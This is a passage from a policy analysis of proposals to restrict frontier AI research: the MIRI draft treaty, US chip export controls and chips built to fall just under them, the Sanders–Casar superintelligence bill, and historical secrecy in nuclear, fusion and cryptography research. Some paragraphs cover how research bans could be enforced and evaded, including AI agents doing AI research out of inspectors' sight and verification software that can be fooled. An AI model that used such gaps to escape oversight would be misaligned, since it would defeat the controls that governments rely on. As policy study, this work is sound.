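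Both drafts allow the matrix theorem because its method is faster only for matrices far too large to exist, so it does not improve any way of training AI. But that judgment depends on knowing the result. Article VIII covers research activities as well as findings, so a reviewer might have to rule before the work was finished, when the project would look like an attempt to make the most common operation in AI much faster.

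Brain mapping is biology research, so neither draft restricts a connectome made to study epilepsy. The book draft restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning, which probably covers Eon's plan to emulate a mouse brain. Flourish's search for the brain's learning algorithm would fall under either that clause or the one on training methods, depending on what it found. The November draft does not restrict other paradigms until they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, but its commentary lists connectomics and brain-inspired AI as possible later additions. By then many of the maps would be public, as the fly maps already are, so a restriction could limit how people use them but could not withdraw them.

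### Applications and approved techniques

The November draft permits and even encourages AI research for specific purposes, including drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive abilities. This would protect much useful research, such as work on networks that read X-rays or forecast the weather.

The condition is hard to judge early, because general methods often begin as work on a specific application. The transformer and the AI version of byte-pair encoding came from research on translation, and the first competitive diffusion models borrowed a network design from medical imaging. In 2017 a reviewer might well have classified the transformer as application research. It greatly reduced training compute, but that would have warned only a reviewer who expected the saving to carry over to other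 tasks.

A second safeguard in the November draft restricts the use of new methods rather than their invention. The treaty's technical body would keep a list of approved AI techniques, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those. Before such a run, the developer would hand over the training code and give officials access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The book draft has no such list, and it lets a run go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, a period the agency may extend.

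The list reverses the usual burden of proof. Nobody would have needed to foresee in 1933 that a matrix routine would matter to AI, because a developer could not use the routine in a large run until the technical body had approved it. An unfamiliar technique in the code would also be evidence that someone had done restricted research. The list could even let a government leave general-purpose research alone and instead control its use in large runs.

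The treaty is weakest on small runs, because it lets anyone train with any technique below 10^22 FLOP. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, 24 used less than that in their published experiments, and none used as much as 10^24. The list would not have stopped researchers from inventing most of these methods. It could have kept the methods out of large, monitored runs, but not out of a secret data centre.

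### Who draws the boundary

Restricted research would be either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available for international review. They would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish it. Neither draft gives a test for deciding between the two categories. A chipmaker developing a new manufacturing process, for example, could continue under supervision if the research were controlled, but would have to stop if it were banned.

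A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would make that decision. It would also interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and propose changes to the boundary. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it.

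In the book draft, that council has 15 members and decides most matters by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to approve a change. In the November draft, the council starts with the United States and China, and each can veto any change. Suppose the head of the technical body restricted a new training method that an American laboratory had found. After 30 days, the United States could refuse to extend the restriction, and the laboratory could then legally publish the method. China could not reverse this in a later vote, because the United States could veto the change. The veto makes it more plausible that both countries would join, but it also makes it hard to restrict more research when one of them benefits from it.

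The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen summed up this part of the draft as a committee that decides what counts as research towards artificial general intelligence and then bans it. Benson-Tilsen was glad to see a serious attempt and had no better idea, but worried that the committee would face heavy pressure to restrict less, and could then draw a boundary that did not work and pretend that it did. Benson-Tilsen suggested several tests that might make the category clearer. One of the drafters replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII and would probably spend a couple of months on the problem.

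No later draft has supplied those details. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, restates the November wording, and the proceedings version that Scher and colleagues published in July refers readers to the 2025 paper for the articles. The MIRI governance team's publication list shows no newer text through September 2026. Two papers from June describe the restrictions more loosely. Barnett gives research on general-purpose AI capabilities and on distributed training as examples of restricted research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes chip design only as a possibility and treats what to restrict as outside its scope.

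A committee may be unavoidable, since any fixed list would miss the next unexpected method. But under the drafts, the committee would have to both interpret the rule and, in effect, write it case by case, because "materially advance" means little without examples and thresholds. Researchers would learn what the rule meant only by asking the committee.

### How many people the rule would cover

Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers near the boundary and penalise those who crossed it. The agency would also need a secure way for people to report discoveries made by accident. Such reports matter for general-purpose research because a mathematician could find a much faster training method without looking for one. Reporting works only if discoverers recognise what they have found, which OpenAI may not have done with the circuit theorem in its matrix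 paper.

Foreign officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also monitor researchers' employment. *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It adds researchers' whereabouts, which the November draft leaves out.

Scher and colleagues argue that this is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. Their counts depend heavily on which people a government needs to watch:

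| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical AI skills | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 starts from the 2,708 contributors credited on six major models and adds an allowance for companies that do not publish contributor lists. Some people may appear on more than one list. The hardware figure includes everyone at companies such as Samsung and Intel, even staff whose work has nothing to do with AI. There may be only a few thousand crucial chip researchers.

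The wording of Article VIII determines which of these numbers matters. A rule about large advances in general-purpose AI might mostly affect the 5,000 and some university researchers. The clauses on chips also cover part of the million, although officials could monitor companies instead of individuals, since nobody can build a modern chip factory alone. The book draft's clauses on consumer hardware and other AI paradigms cover anyone with a computer and an idea. None of the counts includes the mathematicians, operating-system designers and neuroscientists whose work AI researchers later adapt.

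Barnett's catalogue partly supports watching companies. It attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to industry researchers and seven to academics. But the academic work includes FlashAttention, AdamW and the Edinburgh version of byte-pair encoding, so a government that watched only companies would miss some of the most widely used methods. The catalogue may also exaggerate industry's share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

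### Whether inspectors could find the research

Chips are easier to count than researchers only if the research needs many chips, and about half of Barnett's innovations needed no more than eight H100s. The treaty would leave up to 16 unmonitored. Of the 23 innovations for which Barnett gives hardware figures, 15 fit within that limit and another two exceed it by about 2%. The original transformer took less than a tenth of one H100's computing power, and FlashAttention took about 2.6 H100s' worth.

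Methods for spreading a training run over many chips are the main exception. One used the computing power of 484 H100s, so monitoring would probably detect similar work inside a data centre. The amount of hardware used for new methods has also more than doubled each year. If that continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, far too many to escape monitoring, unless researchers under a ban found methods that need fewer. Scher concludes that clusters of about eight H100s are effectively undetectable.

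Scher lists 28 measures that could help governments enforce a research ban. Eight would help find secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that admit to doing related work, such as AI companies that still serve their old models. These organisations might have to register research plans in advance, submit papers before publication and let an AI system check their code. Five measures check what monitored chips are doing, and three try to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

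Some of these measures could start quickly. An American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others have serious technical problems. Software that checks whether a chip is being used for restricted research can be fooled, and nobody can yet prove that a model is unable to do such research. Several measures could also help a government spy on its critics or suppress legitimate science, a risk that Scher acknowledges.

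Few of the measures would help with general-purpose research. Advance registration applies to organisations that already seem risky, so Aggarwal and Vitter would have had no reason to register their 1988 paper on sorting files. Even for registered work, Scher notes that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. The measures are better suited to the adaptation step, when someone writes new AI training code and tests it on AI chips.

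A ban could still reduce research even if it didn't catch most violators, because companies would stop funding illegal work and most researchers would stop doing it. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The effect of this drop on a compute limit depends on how progress responds to effort. Suppose methods now improve threefold a year. If progress fell in proportion to effort, the next threefold improvement would take ten years at 10% of current effort and a hundred years at 1%. But many researchers duplicate each other's work, so losing most of them might slow progress less than proportionally. If progress fell only with the square root of effort, the same improvement would take about three years at 10% and ten years at 1%.

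Both calculations assume that effort depends on people. AI agents already improve attention software without human help, and Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments could monitor these systems more closely than they could ethically monitor people. But an agent can be copied onto any suitable computer, and it has no employer, salary or conference attendance for an inspector to check. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A hidden project currently needs chips and skilled researchers, who may reveal it, but it will need only chips once AI can do the research.

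## Rules on chips and AI systems instead of research

Officials avoid most of these problems if they regulate chips and AI systems instead of research. They can measure a chip's speed or count the operations used to train a model, and compare the result with a limit, without predicting where a line of research will lead. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips this way since October 2022. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would regulate AI systems by banning superintelligence.

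### A limit and the chips built to pass it

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring a licence to send the fastest AI chips to China, and said it would normally refuse one. The rule scores each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a company cannot lower the score by quoting the chip's speed in a different format.

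A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials added the second condition because large training runs need fast links between chips. About a month later Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with the same arithmetic speed but with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in 2023.

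The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. DeepSeek's engineers made up for the slow links with systems research, and then published their methods. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 groups of arithmetic units to handle communication, and scheduled the transfers to overlap with calculation.

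In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on links, so any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. Because a manufacturer could have split one large chip into several small ones, the bureau also introduced performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scored at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Slightly weaker chips fell into a lower tier, for which sellers had to notify the government in advance. This tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

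Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, just below both limits of the lower tier.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
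| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |

The 2023 limits were much harder to design around than the 2022 ones. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic speed, while the H20 has only 15% of the H100's. But the bureau had not limited memory speed, and the H20 reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, compared with about 3.3 for the H100. The H20 is therefore faster at serving a single user, because memory speed is the limit in that case. Generating text also became a larger part of training as developers turned to reinforcement learning. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion.

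Officials took a year to close the first gap in the chip rules and another year and a half to close the second, while Nvidia designed its replacement chips in weeks or months.

### Gaming cards

The 2022 rule did not affect gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which came out that month, scores about 5,285, but the rule did not cover it because it has no fast links to other cards. Once the bureau dropped the condition on links, it needed another way to exclude gaming cards, so it exempted chips that were not "designed or marketed" for data centres if they scored below 4,800. A gaming card above that score needed a licence or advance notice to the government.

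The RTX 4090 was over the limit, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11% fewer cores and a score of about 4,700. Its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090 D, scores about 4,750. The 4090 D has a density of about 7.7, so Nvidia would have needed a licence to export the same chip as a data-centre product. Nvidia sells a data-centre card, the L40S, that uses the same silicon design as the RTX 4090.

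So the bureau had to consider purpose even in a rule about speed. Purpose is easier to judge for a product than for a research project, because an official can look at the product's packaging, price and cooling. Buyers can still ignore the intended use. Workshops in China have remounted RTX 4090s on boards that fit into servers, and the volunteers behind Pluralis-8B trained a language model mostly on consumer cards. The exemption let some computing power through, but it spared nearly everyone who buys a card for games.

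### The rules since 2025

The limits have been both tightened and loosened since then. In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AMD first developed for graphics cards. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It would also have required licences to export the parameters of models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, unless the developer had published them. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, before companies had to comply. In the summer it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again in return for 15% of the revenue.

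In January 2026 the bureau began to consider some stronger chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. A chip qualifies if it scores below 21,000 and its memory delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with the H100's score of 15,832 and 4,800 gigabytes a second, qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so this time the government seems to have set the limit around existing chips. Sellers must also have the chips tested in the United States, and may ship at most half as many to China as they sell to American customers.

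Some members of Congress want tighter control. The *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a Senate bill with sponsors from both parties, concerns exports of advanced chips to "high-risk actors". It was introduced in April 2026 and sent to the banking committee (LegiScan, 2026).

Between 2022 and 2026, the strongest chip that a Chinese company could hope to buy openly went from slightly below an A100 to well above an H100. Research had little to do with that change. Even when a government can measure chips precisely, it can still change the limit.

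### When a conversation counts as an export

Export controls cover technology as well as goods, such as the design files for a chip or instructions for a manufacturing step. Under the deemed export rule, showing or explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa joins an American factory that uses a controlled process, the employer may need a licence before explaining it to them. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

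The deemed export rule would have very large effects if it applied to all AI research, because so many researchers in American laboratories come from abroad. Two exemptions limit it. In the 2023 revision, the bureau left the new AI chip controls out of the rule, although other controls on chipmaking technology still apply. The older and broader exemption covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It dates from a directive President Reagan signed in 1985. A project loses this exemption if the researchers agree to keep its results secret for commercial or security reasons.

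A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford can work on a new version of FlashAttention without a licence if the team is free to publish. The exemption also covers companies that let their researchers publish, and material that is already public falls outside export controls. This test is easy to apply because a reviewer can check whether the work is open without deciding what it might be used for. It also avoids the constitutional problems that restricting publication would raise.

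But the test protects published research, which weakens a compute limit most widely. The transformer, DiLoCo, Muon and PagedAttention all spread because their inventors published them. A published method helps everybody rather than a single company, including the countries that the chip controls target.

The export rules restrict some research indirectly. They cover the equipment that prints and etches advanced chips, so Chinese engineers have to study new manufacturing processes without the best machines. Since 2022, Americans have also needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and equipment makers have withdrawn staff from those factories. These measures slow chipmaking research because it depends on a few machines that very few companies can build. Work like Muon doesn't depend on any comparable machine that governments could withhold, and its inventors needed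 only eight H100s for half an hour.

### A ban on superintelligent systems

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply the product approach to AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Both bills are in committee. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of AI companies support the proposal, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

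It has three main parts, which depend on different definitions. The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system is covered if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Ganglani (2026) points out in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a narrow model that could design a deadly pathogen might therefore qualify.

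*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September summary, had used a broader definition of superintelligence. It covered any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, new research could have made an existing model illegal, because a published method for improving models cheaply would have made every system it worked on easy to modify. The press release for the bill's introduction, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes only a system that exceeds people across most domains.

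The second part is a temporary pause on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. The bill provides for adjusting this threshold each year. It is about half the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

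The third part covers systems that might help to create superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by six examples. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and a company could not use such a system internally.

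A court could dissolve a company that broke the law. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that companies could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, and that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected or disabled.

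### What the bill would catch

Reason's best argument against the bill is that it would outlaw AI that people already use, by its sponsors' own account. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, they said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers, which is another of the listed traits. Lawyers could argue about "greatly accelerate", but "automate" has no such qualification. Because the bill also bans possession, anyone who had downloaded a capable coding model might be breaking the law, even if they used it only to maintain a shop's website.

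The criminal penalties would also cover recklessness, which generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A manager who never intended to build a forbidden system could still be criminally liable for releasing a new coding agent while knowing it might have one of the traits. Because the prison sentence could be as long as 20 years and the phrase "could lead to" is so broad, a careful lawyer would advise a company to avoid anything close to what the law forbids.

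A supporter could answer that the bill is meant to stop current systems. Casar said at the bill's introduction that it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". This answer addresses the complaint about leading AI companies, but not the one about everyone else who has such a model. A narrower clause could apply only to developers or to people who use a system for AI research.

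The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects for a different reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a pause of some years may be necessary and says he has long wanted a federal AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence.

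### Whether it reaches research in other fields

The sponsors' summaries describe no restrictions on chip design, systems software or brain research. The bill regulates AI systems, which don't include lithography processes, ways of managing memory or maps of a fly's brain. The only measure in the summaries that concerns hardware is export controls, which the sponsors mention as a tool of foreign policy. A neuroscientist could still publish the brain's learning method, but the bill would prohibit anyone from using it to build a superintelligent machine.

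The rule on precursors does cover systems research done by an AI. Tri Dao's team could have written FlashAttention legally. But Nvidia's coding agent, which spent seven days improving attention software without human help, looks very much like a system that can automate part of AI development. So does AlphaEvolve, which sped up Gemini's training and helps run Google's data centres. An engineer could legally make the same improvement as Nvidia's agent by hand, but the agent would be illegal even if Nvidia never released it.

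The pause would also slow human research on methods whose value is apparent only in runs above 10^25 FLOP, but it would leave nearly all small experiments unaffected.

### A narrower ban on AI that builds AI

Casar now also wants a shorter bill targeting recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Reason reports that Casar called such a "skinny bill" an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might win Republican votes. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. But bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to introduce either proposal again.

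The narrower ban does not yet have a definition. When an interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the larger act, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. Ganglani explains that a definition is hard to write because self-improvement comes in degrees. An automatic search for good training settings, which laboratories have used for many years, is already a weak form of it, and a coding agent that writes and runs tests of its own work is a stronger one.

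This ban would restrict research according to who does it. People could study any subject, but AI systems could not do AI research for them. The effect on a compute limit could be substantial. Reason reports that the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the pace of progress doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, removing AI would bring the pace down to less than 1.5 times the earlier rate. The ban would not affect that earlier rate, so methods would still improve at least as fast as they did in 2024.

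A ban on AI systems doing AI research would also be difficult to enforce among people who use AI for ordinary programming. An engineer who asks a model to fix one function in a training program is doing AI research and using the model as a tool. If the engineer instead asks the model to find any change that makes training faster, and checks the result a week later, the model has done most of the research. Someone would have to decide where between these two cases the offence begins.

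### Whether a ban needs a measurable line

Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI safety, criticised bans of this kind a year before the bill, in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). Hernandez objects to proposals that forbid artificial general intelligence (AGI) and define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. Under that definition, a court can be sure that a system is AGI only after humans are extinct, when no courts would exist. A law therefore has to forbid something that comes earlier and that an official can recognise.

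Hernandez's model is nuclear control, where inspectors and governments use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI, Hernandez suggests capabilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a large scale or deceiving people systematically, but only as illustrations. If specialists don't supply precise thresholds, Hernandez expects politicians to regulate compute instead, because it is easy to measure, and company lawyers to find ways around the rules. The A800 is a good example of what Hernandez fears, since it complied with the letter of the 2022 rule with no loss of arithmetic speed.

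Benson-Tilsen had earlier doubted that precision matters so much, noting in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* that courts already judge things nobody can measure. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended and believed. A company that hired physicists to build a nuclear bomb and destroy a city would presumably not escape punishment by saying that they had so far only done theory on a whiteboard. Benson-Tilsen adds that a ban could work without catching everyone, because researchers want to publish and want society to approve of their work.

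Hernandez answers that society survives when a court confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a similar mistake about AGI. Ordinary criminal law can also send people to prison, while Hernandez expected a ban on AGI to resemble the EU's AI Act. That act prohibits selling or using certain systems but not developing them, and it relies mainly on fines, which a company could treat as a cost of doing business.

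The Sanders–Casar bill meets that last concern, because it covers development and includes prison penalties. It also partly meets Hernandez's main demand. The clause on disempowering humanity describes an outcome, but it applies to a system that has the ability, so a regulator could act before the system used that ability. The list of precursors is an attempt to name earlier warning signs. However, the bill lacks a measure. A limit on the automation of research would need something like a standard set of research tasks and a score that no system may reach.

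The nuclear comparison also becomes less accurate over time. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, and although better designs need somewhat less, 8 kilograms is about as dangerous as it was decades ago. The same amount of compute, however, can train a more capable model every year. Tests of ability avoid this problem, since a model that can copy itself fails the test no matter how much compute was used to train it. But nobody can test a model until it has been built, and by then it may already have escaped or been stolen.

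Vague standards and measurable limits probably suit different offenders. Benson-Tilsen's standard works best against a company that openly says it is building superintelligence, because the company's own plans are evidence of intent. It would deter such a company even without a numerical limit. It is much weaker against a general-purpose project, whose members sincerely have another aim. A numerical limit applies to both alike, and members of the general-purpose project would know they are safe as long as they stay below it.

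### What continues below the limit

If research remains free, a limit of 10^25 FLOP weakens at whatever rate methods improve. The yearly adjustment could compensate, but only if officials were willing to lower the figure by a great deal:

| If methods improve each year by a factor of | The limit needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1.57 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 10^22 |

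The middle figure is below the 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP that a small group of participants used to train Covenant-72B over the internet. At the lowest figure, officials would regulate training runs that 16 H100s can finish in two to three weeks at a realistic 35 to 50% of full speed. Such a limit would affect many universities and small companies with no interest in superintelligence. An adjustment that only kept up with the growth of ordinary computing would raise the figure and make the problem worse.

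Export controls on chips have a similar problem. They limit each chip's speed but not the software that runs on it, and software that doubles training speed helps a buyer as much as doubling the number of permitted chips. The controls have still delayed Chinese laboratories. A laboratory needs nearly seven H20s to do arithmetic as fast as one H100, and software doesn't double training speed often enough to close that gap quickly.

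Three newer proposals rely on testing finished models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills, which would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. The regulator would judge models by what they can do, so a more efficient training method would not by itself let a dangerous model through. But the regulator has to know that the model exists. A few companies can now afford to train the most capable systems, and with each improvement in methods or chips, more developers could train a comparable one unnoticed.

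## Earlier attempts to restrict research

Limits on research itself, like those in the MIRI draft treaty, have precedents in nuclear physics, cryptography and biology. In each field, research with a dangerous use was closely related to a much broader science, and somebody had to decide which experiments, calculations or papers to stop.

### Secret from the moment of discovery

Physicists began withholding nuclear research before any government required it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard led an effort to hold back results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important was a 1940 measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, which meant that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. If they had measured correctly,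 withholding the American result would have achieved little.

Congress turned this secrecy into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it revised in 1954. The act covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, and using these materials to generate energy, unless officials have released it. The data is secret even if nobody has stamped a document, so a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has created a secret without seeing a government paper. Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government didn't have to show that anyone had leaked the information, only that it met the act's definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the act requires.

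The magazine *The Progressive* tested this rule in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken five undergraduate science courses, spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees. He worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check his article for accuracy. The government sued to stop publication.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the judge, Warren (1979), doubted that anyone could build a bomb from the article, because that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some failed approaches, and only five countries then had the weapon. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but people could repair that damage later, while wrongly allowing publication might help to cause a nuclear war.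 He granted the injunction, the first of its kind in American history as far as he knew.

Two weapons reports containing the secret had already stood on open shelves in the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years, after officials released them by mistake. In June Warren kept the injunction anyway, reasoning that such a mistake does not put a secret into the public domain. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby and had worked out a design of his own. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. By trying to block the article, officials had also confirmed that Morland was largely right.

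The rule remains in force. The Federation of American Scientists calls it constitutionally questionable and says it was last used in 2001, when the Department of Energy classified an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers.

Amateurs who looked for the idea found it despite the secrecy, yet no terrorist group is known to have a nuclear weapon. This is probably due more to scarce materials than to secret documents. Anyone who knows the design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and the plants that make them are large, expensive and hard to hide. AI chips are the nearest equivalent, but companies sell them by the million, and researchers can test many new methods with only eight. Mark and Scher add that people can share AI research, and even begin developing AI, on a personal computer.

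### Laser fusion

The Atomic Energy Act also affected scientists who wanted to generate electricity. In laser fusion, lasers crush a tiny pellet of hydrogen until its nuclei fuse and release energy. Some of the physics is the same as in a hydrogen bomb, so the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear research, classified the whole field. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) dates the first classification guidance to 1964.

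The Atomic Energy Commission later tried to define the restriction more precisely. In July 1970 its *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970) classified calculations and tests of how lasers could implode material to "high compression". Five months later *Classification Bulletin WNP-36* (1970) specified compression of tenfold or greater. Both bulletins also covered work that compressed hydrogen to one gram-atom per cubic centimetre, about 14 times the density of liquid hydrogen. Research that confined the fuel only with electric and magnetic fields, the main rival route to fusion power, stayed open.

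A numerical threshold is easier to apply than the words "significantly" and "dramatically" in the MIRI draft treaty, but researchers can't always tell beforehand whether their work will cross it. In the late 1960s, the physicist Keith Brueckner set out to calculate how a laser heats a hydrogen pellet, and his results unexpectedly showed the pellet imploding. However, *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) records that he had known the hydrogen bomb's design since 1953 and later accepted that it had influenced his work in some way.

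In 1969 the commission's security officers told Brueckner to stop. A few months later the commission let him and a private company, KMS, continue under secrecy rules, and he remembered the delay as reasonable. KMS calculated that a laser pulse of one kilojoule could ignite a pellet. Weapons scientists at the Livermore laboratory checked those calculations with a secret program and predicted a result about a thousand times worse, but KMS did not know about this forecast. KMS built its laser and in 1974 detected neutrons from fusion, but only about as many as Livermore had predicted. Ignition turned out to need at least a megajoule, a thousand times what KMS had planned for.

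Livermore's scientists published their own account of laser compression in 1972 without warning Brueckner. He was upset that they printed things he had been required to leave out of his own papers because of secrecy. Inverse credits his patent applications with prompting the release of Livermore's early work. One patent he filed for in 1970 was not granted until 1981.

By August 1974 the commission had released nearly everything about direct drive, in which the lasers strike the pellet itself. It kept indirect drive secret because that method works much like a bomb. The lasers heat a small metal container, and X-rays from the container crush the pellet. The government released that method in 1991 and nearly all the remaining laboratory work in December 1993. According to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994), researchers abroad had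 by then repeated and published many of the secret American results. Secrecy News (2021) lists laser fusion scientists among several groups that wanted information from the Department of Energy's openness campaign of the 1990s, and describes the campaign's lasting effect as limited.

Some computer codes and target designs are still secret, and the National Research Council warns that a commercial power plant that depended on them would be much harder to build. It also warns that denying information to other countries can push some of them into covert programmes.

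Laser fusion resembles general-purpose research more than bomb design does, because many of its scientists wanted something other than bombs. Officials took 29 years to separate most of the harmless work from the dangerous work, even though the field had few laboratories and no product to sell. An equally slow review of chip manufacturing or operating systems would delay products that billions of people use.

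### Codes and code-makers

Designing a new cipher takes only a mathematician and a computer, and no scarce material like plutonium. Until the 1970s, almost all cryptography research in the United States took place at the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap.

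The next year an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main American society of electrical engineers that presenting such work to foreigners might break the arms-export law. Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyers. Because a professor could withstand a court case better than a student could, he then presented two students' papers himself at a conference that autumn, and nobody prosecuted him.

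In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications. One was for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other was for a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal power over cryptography papers but settled for a voluntary system. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not order them. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented. The system could keep a paper secret only if everyone who held a copy cooperated. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast encryption software, but someone passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted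 it online.

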